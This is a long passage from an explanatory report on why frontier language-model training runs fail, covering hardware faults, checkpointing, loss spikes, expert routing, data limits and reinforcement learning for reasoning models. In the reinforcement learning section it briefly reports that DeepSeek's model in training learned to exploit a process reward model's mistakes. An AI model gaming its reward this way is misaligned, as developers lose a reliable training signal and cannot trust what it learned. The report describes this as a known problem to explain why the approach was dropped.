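The formula is only approximate when losses are this large. But checkpoint losses grow with the square root of the number of chips, while restart losses grow in direct proportion to it, so restarting quickly matters more than saving quickly on very large clusters.

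For Llama 3, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that saving a checkpoint took about 2.4 seconds, and that checkpoints and repeated work took up 2.1% of the run. Meta said only that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, so the full loss may have been several times higher. A loss of 10% would come to about 17 minutes per interruption, counting the 47 planned interruptions as well as the unplanned ones. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work by Meta's staff.

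### A year of failures on two clusters

Llama 3 was a single run, but *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers four million jobs run over 11 months on two other Meta clusters, which had about 16,000 and 8,000 older GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, with eight GPUs to a server. Kokolis and colleagues used this rate to project 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for one on 131,072. The smaller cluster's rate of 2.34 would give about five hours for the 16,384-GPU job, so Llama 3's three hours falls between the two estimates. Overall, the time between failures was close to inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, but jobs on 1,024 GPUs went 7.9 hours between failures, when the fitted rate implies more than a day.

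The failure rate also varied over the year, from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per thousand server-days. A faulty driver was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. Some apparent increases occurred only because a new health check detected faults that had previously been missed. Failures were also difficult to diagnose. A GPU that times out may be healthy but waiting for another that has crashed, so the first error message often points to the wrong machine.

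Meta's engineers identified 40 "lemon" servers that kept causing jobs to fail but passed the routine checks. They made up under 2% of either cluster, and finding them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. Even so, Kokolis and colleagues calculated that a 12,000-GPU job on the larger cluster could spend 90% of its time productively only if a save took around ten seconds or the failure rate fell from 6.5 to about 1.

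### Chips that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because the defective chip miscalculates and keeps running. Meta (2025) estimates that it now affects about one device in a thousand, which would mean around 16 chips in a cluster the size of Llama 3's. It caused six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

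Sometimes the error produces a value that isn't a number, such as the result of dividing zero by zero. That value spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster halts. A wrong but plausible number is worse, because it enters the averaged gradient and reaches every copy of the model. According to Meta, it can take weeks or months to notice the effects. Going back to a checkpoint may not help, since the faulty chip may still be in the cluster.

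Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how much this harms a model, using 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for giving wrong answers. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both, with every operation in the same order, so that any difference had to come from the fault. On the worst server, the error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the gradient's size. In pre-training, the loss on every faulty server stayed almost identical to its healthy partner's, while their parameters drifted steadily apart.

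Drift doesn't necessarily make a model worse. When Ma and colleagues gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had come in another order. But on one faulty server the loss suddenly jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. Each affected model trained entirely on a faulty server, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large cluster, where one bad gradient is averaged with many good ones.

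Ma and colleagues found that arithmetic checksums did not catch the errors reliably, and concluded that repeating calculations on other hardware may be the best test. Watching for suspicious updates and repeating only those steps takes less computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) showed in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that this works on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

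Meta and Google both trained successful models despite these errors, so silent corruption is unlikely to explain many of the reported disappointments. It may mainly make problems harder to diagnose, because engineers have to consider bad hardware as well as bad code whenever a run behaves oddly.

### What the GPT-4.5 team said

OpenAI's engineers faced that problem with GPT-4.5. In April 2025 the company published a conversation between Altman and three people who had worked on the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of its pre-training; Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency and algorithms. The conversation is OpenAI's account of its own work and includes no failure counts or loss figures, but the speakers are unusually frank about what went wrong.

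According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the conversation, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was coming. The goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. The team spent about a year preparing for the final run. It did several large trial runs and checked that each planned improvement still helped as the scale increased. The project eventually took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

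They still started the run with unsolved problems, as they said they nearly always do, because fixing everything first would take unreasonably long. No single cluster had enough computing power, so they trained the model across several. GPUs in different clusters still have to combine their updates, over longer and slower links, and a fault in one cluster can hold up the others. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4's software could not have handled the run without changes. Among other things, they changed state management, which is broadly how the system keeps track of the parameters and other data it needs to continue.

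Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL's account of the talk, Tootoonchian said that at OpenAI's scale the team sees types of failure that the manufacturers have never seen. The failure rate dropped considerably as engineers learned to handle the causes. Early in the run, the projected time to completion was about two years. That estimate fell as the team fixed problems during the run, and morale improved as it fell.

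The best-known bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library that much of the industry uses for training. OpenAI's team had several unexplained problems with apparently unrelated symptoms, including a crash that occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps. They voted on the most likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The team had written custom code for most of the heavy computation but used PyTorch for some minor operations. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was using a path through torch.sum that most users would never reach. With certain data, that path accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory. Once the team fixed it, all the unexplained problems disappeared.

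The crash was rare enough that OpenAI could have restarted from a checkpoint each time and ignored it. But the bug's other symptoms would have continued, and according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, these included wrong results that raised no error. Small tests are also likely to miss such bugs. A bug that occurs once per million GPU-hours would appear about every ten hours on 100,000 GPUs, but a trial on 100 GPUs would have to run for more than a year, on average, to hit it once.

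Software can also spoil a model without crashing. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the training of the AuroraGPT models at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The program stored its main copy of the parameters in a 16-bit format that, near the value 1, can only represent numbers about 0.008 apart. One group of parameters started at exactly 1, and each update should have changed them by about 0.00002. Those changes were lost to rounding, so the parameters stayed at 1 for more than 17,000 steps. The loss curve looked reasonable, but the model did no better than chance on a test of easy science questions. Storing the main copy in 32 bits solved the problem.

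When Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with what OpenAI now knew, the answer was 5 to 10 people. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in doing something for the first time, though the estimate is for repeating an older, smaller run with newer tools. Tootoonchian thought GPT-4.5 had been at the limit of what the previous system could handle, and he wanted better fault tolerance first for another tenfold increase.

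### Why more chips don't always make a run faster

Even if nothing broke, a developer could not keep adding chips indefinitely. The simplest way to use more chips is to train more copies of the model at once, each on its own text. This enlarges the batch, the amount of text the model processes between updates. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, just as a bigger opinion poll gives a more accurate result, but in both cases the returns diminish. Foreman (2026) explains in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that up to a critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. Beyond that size, the benefit levels off and training tends to become unstable.

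Meta began training Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens for stability, then raised them to 8 million and later 16 million for efficiency. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, even the largest batch held only about 2,000 sequences for 16,384 GPUs. Researchers at Argonne have less freedom to keep batches small, because the largest grants of time on their supercomputer require jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine. Foreman and colleagues say this forces them to use very large batches, which make training unstable and the models worse.

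The alternative is to divide each copy of the model among more GPUs. Those GPUs must then exchange intermediate results many times in every step, and each exchange adds a delay, however little data it carries. Past a certain point, the GPUs spend more time waiting than calculating.

Together, these limits set a minimum time for a run, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calls the "latency wall". For example, training on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million takes about 6.25 million steps, one after another. If delays mean each step takes at least two seconds, the run will take about 145 days or more, no matter how many GPUs the developer buys. A larger usable batch or a faster network would shorten it. Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030 even with this limit. *Hardware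 Hedging Scaling Risks* gives a rougher guess that adding GPUs of the present kind will stop helping at around a million.

Distance adds to the delays. Messages within Meta's cluster took up to tens of microseconds, while light takes about five milliseconds, at least a hundred times as long, to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Training across distant clusters is therefore practical only if the frequent exchanges stay inside each cluster and the links between clusters carry little more than the combined gradients. The GPT-4.5 team expected that any run on ten million GPUs would be "semi-synchronous", with some parts not waiting for all the others.

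### Faster recovery, and whether failures limit scaling

The clearest recent measurements of remedies come from Argonne. For a model with 20 billion parameters, an ordinary save stopped training for 23.6 seconds while the machines wrote 232 gigabytes to storage. Foreman's team cut the pause to 5.4 seconds by changing the program to copy the data quickly into ordinary memory and write it to storage in the background. With a failure every half hour, this would reduce the share of training time lost from 16% to 8%, according to the Young-Daly formula. The first version crashed the job because its background writes competed with training traffic on the same network, so the team limited how many machines could write at once.

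Argonne also keeps spare servers, for example 10 for a job that needs 512. On 23 May 2026, one run stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. After 30 minutes, a monitoring program killed it, another program replaced one server on a guess, and training was starting again within seconds. The run reached step 296 before the job's allotted time ran out. The recovery needed no human help, but half an hour of idle time is expensive. Argonne's models are also far smaller than commercial ones.

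In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, OpenAI engineers Mark Handley and Greg Steinbrecher describe a new network design that the company is sharing openly. They say it removes a key barrier to further scaling. Tootoonchian had asked for something similar in 2025, a network that would handle its own faults so that the training software didn't have to.

Alexander Erben and Ege Erdil argued in a 2024 Epoch AI article that hardware failures will not limit scaling. A run would make almost no progress if saving a checkpoint took as long as the average gap between failures. They calculated that a model like Llama 3, with 2.5-second saves, would reach that point at about 70 million GPUs. Copying each GPU's data to the memory of four other GPUs instead of to storage would cut the save time to 0.32 seconds and raise the limit to about 560 million GPUs. Google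 DeepMind used a similar method for Gemini. A cluster of a million GPUs would need only about 480 spare servers, under 0.4% of the total, even if each replacement took a day.

But a developer would give up long before those limits. At the failure rate Epoch AI uses, the Young-Daly formula implies that checkpoint losses would reach 10% at about 360,000 GPUs if each save takes 2.5 seconds, or about 2.8 million GPUs if each takes 0.32 seconds. Restarts are a tighter constraint. With a million GPUs and a failure every three minutes, the system would have to recover within 18 seconds to keep restart losses to 10%. Epoch AI estimates that reloading Llama 3 from storage would take about five minutes, and another failure would usually occur in that time.

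Erben and Erdil's conclusion therefore depends on recovering from memory, with spare servers already running. Developers could also use fault-tolerant training, in which the surviving copies of the model carry on without the broken one. With 128 copies, losing one would slow training by less than 1% until a replacement joined. Both approaches assume that the copies rarely fail together. A power cut could destroy several at once, so developers would still need some checkpoints in storage. Erben and Erdil acknowledge that these are hard engineering problems, but their calculation doesn't rule out much larger clusters. It also leaves out the engineers' time, and GPT-4.5 required a great deal of it.

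## Why can a recipe that works on a small model disappoint on a large one?

A training run can go wrong on reliable chips if the recipe is bad. The recipe is the developer's choice of network design, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), learning rate (the size of those updates), batch size and data. Developers usually get only one attempt at their largest model, so they test recipes on small models and extrapolate.

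### From small tests to one large run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, shows the procedure in unusual detail. (K2-Horizon is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model discussed below from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.) The developers trained small models at a range of learning rates and found which worked best at each size. The best rate was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large should get half the learning rate. They used this rule to guide their choice of learning rates up to the flagship, which has 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Its peak learning rate was 0.00014, compared with 0.0008 for the smallest model in the family.

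Larger models need smaller steps because each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. Common optimisers move every weight by roughly the learning rate, so in a layer twice as wide, twice as many small changes add up and the output moves about twice as far. Halving the learning rate cancels this. If the depth stays the same, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, which gives the 1/√N rule. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues proposed building the correction into the model layer by layer, so that the best learning rate for a narrow model stays close to the best for a wide one.

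Other choices are harder to transfer. The K2-Horizon developers first planned to train the flagship on batches of 67 million tokens. They tested a scaled-down version of that plan on three small models, then tried batches half that size. The smaller batches cut the final training loss by 3% to 5%. On text held back from training, the loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% on two of the models and rose by 0.1% on the third. The developers halved the flagship's batch size based on this evidence, which was about all they could get without training a much larger model.

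A small test can also mislead because of how the developer tuned it. While developing its later model, Kimi K3, Moonshot compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the two schedules needed quite different settings, so using the same settings for both would have favoured whichever schedule they suited better. Moonshot searched for the best settings for each schedule separately.

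### Why the loss spikes

Even a well-tuned run can become unstable. In a loss spike, the loss jumps within a few steps, then either recovers or keeps climbing until the model is unusable. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) lists such episodes in the training of GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA, so the problem predates the disappointments of 2024.

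The simplest mechanism is overshooting. We can think of the loss as a valley and the model as a ball at distance x from the lowest point. If the valley's curvature is k and the learning rate is η, one step moves the ball from x to (1 − ηk)x. When ηk is 1.5, the ball crosses to the other side and ends up half as far from the lowest point. When ηk is 2.1, it crosses and ends up 10% further away, and each later step takes it further still. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) works through a two-parameter example in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then falls again after the ball lands in a flatter part of the valley, where the same learning rate is safe. Whether loss spikes in large runs happen this way is still an open question.

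Instability depends partly on chance, so a small test may miss it. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters. Two diverged and two stayed stable. To get a usable estimate of the risk, the researchers had to repeat each experiment with 20 seeds, which is too expensive to do with a flagship model.

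### Attention scores that grow too large

One well-understood cause is in the attention mechanism. The model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, then multiplies the query by each key to get a score, so doubling the size of both vectors quadruples the score. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 27% and 73%, while scores of 10 and 20 give 0.005% and 99.995%. With weights that extreme, the model draws almost entirely on a single token, and a small change in the parameters can make it switch abruptly to another.

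When the developers of Marin, an open project, moved from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, they ran into spikes in the loss. They had started with the data mix that worked best at 8 billion, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin's retrospective says the old recipe mostly transferred, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. The team had tolerated earlier spikes because the loss recovered quickly and several people they consulted thought this was fine. When the spikes persisted, they tried limiting the size of updates, ignoring outlying gradients, skipping the steps where spikes occurred and changing the optimiser. The blogger Mukherjee reports that none of this worked.

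The Marin team eventually solved the problem with QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model multiplies them. For vectors of 128 numbers, this keeps the score between about -11 and 11, unless the model learns to scale the vectors up again. Raschka says several recent model families use QK-norm, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. He also cautions that the best published comparison, from OLMo 2, doesn't isolate the effect of QK-norm because it also changed the position of other normalising steps. Marin's experience is more persuasive, since the other remedies had already failed.

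Moonshot had the same problem with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It wanted to use Muon, a newer optimiser that lets a model learn more from each token than the usual AdamW does. But *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025) explains that Muon made the attention scores explode when Moonshot scaled it up. Moonshot could not use QK-norm, because Kimi K2 keeps its keys in a compressed form to save memory, so it added a step called QK-Clip instead. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest score in each attention head, one of many parallel attention units, and shrinks that head's query and key weights if the score is above 100. If the score were 400, for example, QK-Clip would halve both sets of weights, which would bring it down to 100.

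InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) reports that Moonshot tried this on a mid-sized model first, and that the scores later settled on their own in the full run. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion training tokens.

### Experts that receive too many tokens or too few

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Motif 3* (2026) describes how this routing can fail. If the router happens to send more tokens to some experts early on, those experts get more training, which makes the router choose them more often. The others learn too little to be worth choosing, and the model wastes part of its capacity.

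The usual remedy is to add a bias to each expert's score and raise it a little whenever the expert gets too few tokens. But the size of this step may suit the start of training and not the end. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that routing could become unstable late in a large run. The model's developers suspected that a constant step caused this once the routing had largely settled, so they made the step adaptive. Choosing a step was even harder for Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts at a time. Small steps adapted too slowly, while large ones made the load swing back and forth. Moonshot instead directly calculated the bias that would give each expert its target share. In its announcement of the model, Kimi described routing and optimisation at this scale as "first-order challenges".

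Experts can fail even when the router balances the load between them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that some experts had effectively died although the router was sending them a normal share of tokens. Its developers also saw activations, the numbers a network passes from layer to layer, grow extremely large in just a few experts.

DeepSeek met a combination of these problems in V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the spikes consistently came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make those values worse. Going back to a checkpoint helped only for a while, because the spikes came back. DeepSeek found two remedies that worked:

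- It let the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the model, which broke the feedback between them. This made training about 20% slower while it was on, so the system switched it on only after a spike and turned it off again later.
- It capped certain values inside each expert at 10.

DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why either works. Motif 3's developers rejected hard caps like DeepSeek's because an extreme value may carry real information, and the model can't learn from a value once it hits the cap. As a compromise, Moonshot used a function in K3 that levels off gradually towards a ceiling of 100.

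### Low precision

Extreme values do more damage when the numbers have few bits. Developers use 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit formats for much of the arithmetic to save time and memory. If a block of numbers between −1 and 1 shares an 8-bit format with evenly spaced levels, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If one number in the block jumps to 100, the levels must be about 0.8 apart to cover it, so a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. Real formats handle this better, but an outlier can still make the other numbers in its block less precise.

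Wider networks allow larger outliers. A common normalising step scales a vector of d numbers so that their typical size is 1, but a single number can still reach √d, which is about 23 in a layer 512 units wide and about 90 in one 8,192 units wide. The K2-Horizon team dealt with this in several of its models, though apparently not the flagship, by normalising smaller groups of numbers separately.

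The developers of Step 3.5 Flash traced some of their loss spikes to low precision in the Muon optimiser, whose calculations are sensitive to rounding. Spikes can also depend on very few tokens. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well overall. The tokens responsible followed no useful pattern, so a developer couldn't filter them out beforehand.

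### Runs with spikes and runs without

The K2-Horizon report uses a single method to count the spikes in a whole family of models. In this table, a rollback means that the developers returned to a checkpoint before the latest one.

| Model | Steps | Spikes | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 1 | 0.1 |
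| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 33 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts), phase 1 | 210,000 | 267 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts), phase 2 | 240,000 | 109 | 11 | 4.6 |

The flagship was the least stable, but instability did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model needed three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-parameter one, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. Most of the spikes were brief and harmless, and half of those in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer.

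Restarting did not always get training past a loss spike. Near step 199,555, the flagship model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The system restarted from step 199,500 and usually hit another spike at almost the same place. After ten restarts, the developers went back to step 196,000 and got past it. New spikes then appeared a little later, and the system restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a further rollback ended the episode. The size of the gradient was not a useful warning sign, because it rose only in the last ten steps before a spike. The deepest rollback of the run discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, just under 1% of the total.

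Other developers of large models report very different experiences. The compute figures below are again based on six operations per parameter per token, but include only active parameters.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reported stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Recurring spikes |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No spikes |
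| K2-Horizon flagship | 375 billion, 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 40 rollbacks |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion, 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No spikes |

The figures for Trinity Large come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The model's developers used Muon and a new way of balancing experts. Step 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, had a single spike during training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot describes its training as stable, but the announcement gives no count of spikes.

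DeepSeek's V3 trained smoothly on about a third of V4-Pro's compute, which fits the idea that larger training runs are less stable. But V4 also had a new attention design and a new optimiser. Across companies, the amount of compute is a poor guide to training stability. K2-Horizon's flagship used less compute than Kimi K2 but had far more trouble, perhaps partly because its developers kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pre-training.

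Developers may not all mean the same thing by "no spikes". The K2-Horizon team's detector flags blips that another developer might not notice on a graph, and developers have more reason to advertise a smooth run than a rough one. Still, Arcee and Step 3.5 Flash's developers published unsmoothed loss curves, and differences in definition can't easily explain forty rollbacks. It seems that good engineering can keep a run stable at a trillion parameters or more, but each new design may need new fixes.

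### Methods that work better at one scale than another

A training run can go smoothly and still disappoint, because an improvement measured on small models may shrink on a large one. Magic, an AI start-up, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Its own first attempts to scale up "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". It now reports a recipe more than ten times as efficient as those of leading open models, built from tens of separate changes. Thirty changes that each saved about 8% of the compute would come close to that total if their effects multiplied. But an 8% effect is easy to confuse with noise in a small test, and a developer who misjudges several such changes will only find out in the large run.

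Small tests can also lead developers to reject a method that would have helped at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls a method scale-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, in small runs and helps more as compute grows. In his made-up example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, so its advantage grows by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that improved at the same rate but started at 0.8 times the efficiency of the old one would waste compute in the small test. By 10²⁵ operations it would be about three times as efficient as the old method, but the developer would already have dropped it.

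The best evidence that a training recipe's benefit can depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025). Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes whose benefit grew with compute.

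The largest gain that depended on scale came from the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The move from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's also helped large models more, because Kaplan's recipe uses too little text, which does little harm in a small run but a great deal in a large one. The gains from most of the other innovations the researchers tested varied little with scale. They conclude that training has become tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers at the frontier, but that those who train small models have gained far less.

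*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that scale-dependence may also result partly from what researchers chose to look for. Compute was growing quickly, so they looked for methods that would make use of it. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found more improvements that work at small scale.

Small tests mislead more the further they are in scale from the final run. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's new methods look 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when tested on a new model with three times the compute, and 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. This modest difference would be much larger across a thousandfold gap in compute. Developers can reduce the risk by testing at several sizes. Trial runs at a hundredth and a tenth of the final compute add 11% to the bill, which is affordable for one complete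 recipe, but testing ten changes separately at a tenth of full scale would use as much compute as the final run.

Extrapolation can work well when the recipe stays the same across sizes. According to backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the Marin team published its predicted loss for a large mixture-of-experts model before training it, and the model did at least slightly better than predicted. The run was about a hundredth the size of the largest in the table above.

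### Is there enough good text?

Small training runs are least useful for testing the data part of a recipe, because a small model never runs out of text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Under Hoffmann's rule, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so two tenfold increases in compute from there would require 330 trillion, roughly the whole stock. A developer could instead put more of the extra compute into a larger model, with some loss of efficiency, or add images, video and private data.

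OpenAI's researchers thought they were already near this limit in 2025. In the conversation about GPT-4.5, Daniel Selsam said compute was growing much faster than data, so data would become the bottleneck unless new algorithms could learn more from the same text. He guessed that people learn language from roughly 100,000 times less data than models do. Altman said compute no longer limited the best models OpenAI could produce. He meant training compute, since he had said at GPT-4.5's release that the company was short of GPUs to serve it.

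When new text runs short, developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as new text, and that further passes gradually became worthless. Their largest model had about 9 billion parameters and was not a mixture of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, meaning that they memorise the training text and handle new text less well. Most of today's largest models are mixtures of experts, so four passes may be too many for them.

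Developers can also have a model write new training text. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 by comparing ten passes over a set of encyclopedia articles with one pass over ten reworded versions. The model correctly answered about 24% of short factual questions after the repeated text and about 29% after the reworded text. Rewording makes the facts in a text easier to learn but doesn't add new ones. DeepSeek, however, filtered mass-produced, machine-written pages out of its web data for V4 to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and quality.

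Better selection of text has probably helped more than people assumed, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten benchmarks, because losses aren't fairly comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data over those years was equivalent to 12.0 times the compute, and better models to 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times.

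However, GPT-4 used roughly two million times as much compute as this experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. That is less than the 9 billion tokens in the 2019 dataset, so the experiment measured the quality of the text but not the effect of running out of it. The benchmarks were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and dataset builders may have chosen their filters with similar tests in mind.

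Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly helped by preventing the kinds of instability described above, which made large runs possible, and a small experiment can't show that benefit. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. A developer who kept only the best text might have to repeat it dozens of times to fill a frontier run, and would probably do better with a larger, less selective dataset.

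## Why was reinforcement learning for reasoning models hard to build?

A shortage of human text matters less in reinforcement learning (RL), because the model writes its own training material and a program grades it. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, o1. Four months after o1's release, DeepSeek published a working method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the algorithm turned out to be simple. It was much harder to keep the algorithm running for thousands of steps on a large model and to find enough tasks worth training on.

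### One training step

An RL system has a generator, which runs the current model, and a trainer, which updates the model's parameters. In each step, the generator produces several rollouts for every problem in a batch. A grading program gives each rollout a reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then makes the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, and sends the new parameters to the generator.

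DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, on 32 problems per step with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of more than five million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A rollout counts as good if it beats the other attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each rollout a score called its advantage:

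advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A single success in eight would get +2.65, so rarer successes have a stronger effect.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, this happens 0.99⁸ = 92% of the time. Even with 64 attempts, it happens 53% of the time. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. The useful problems are the ones it solves only some of the time, and these change as the model improves.

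The training signal is also crude, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. If the model makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. The trainer can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many rollouts.

### The approaches DeepSeek dropped

Rewarding each step of the reasoning can give a finer signal. DeepSeek tried this with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step for correctness. But it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether that step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model took more computation and complicated the system.

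DeepSeek also tried tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The system explores many continuations of a partial answer, and a value model estimates which are promising. A language model has far more options to search than a Go player, who has at most 361 places to put a stone, because it chooses among more than 100,000 tokens thousands of times in a row. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a good enough value model was also difficult.

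DeepSeek gave reasons for these failures but no measurements, and it cautioned that they don't rule out the methods. Both methods were popular guesses in late 2024 about how o1 worked, so the negative results probably saved other developers some time.

Even the method that worked failed in DeepSeek's early experiments, which used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models wrote longer answers as training went on, but they mostly repeated themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME. Gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and DeepSeek concluded that the base model has to be large enough. But a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had built for mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. A base model's earlier training seems to matter as well as its size. A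 team that had tested the method only on small general-purpose models could reasonably have dropped it.

Default settings could also mislead developers. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an extra model to estimate the expected reward. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly as well when it was 1.0.

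### Answers that become too alike

GRPO needs the attempts at a problem to differ, but training makes them more alike, because it keeps raising the probability of whatever worked. Researchers track this with entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Entropy is zero if the model always picks the same token, and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to earlier runs:

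R = −a × exp(H) + b

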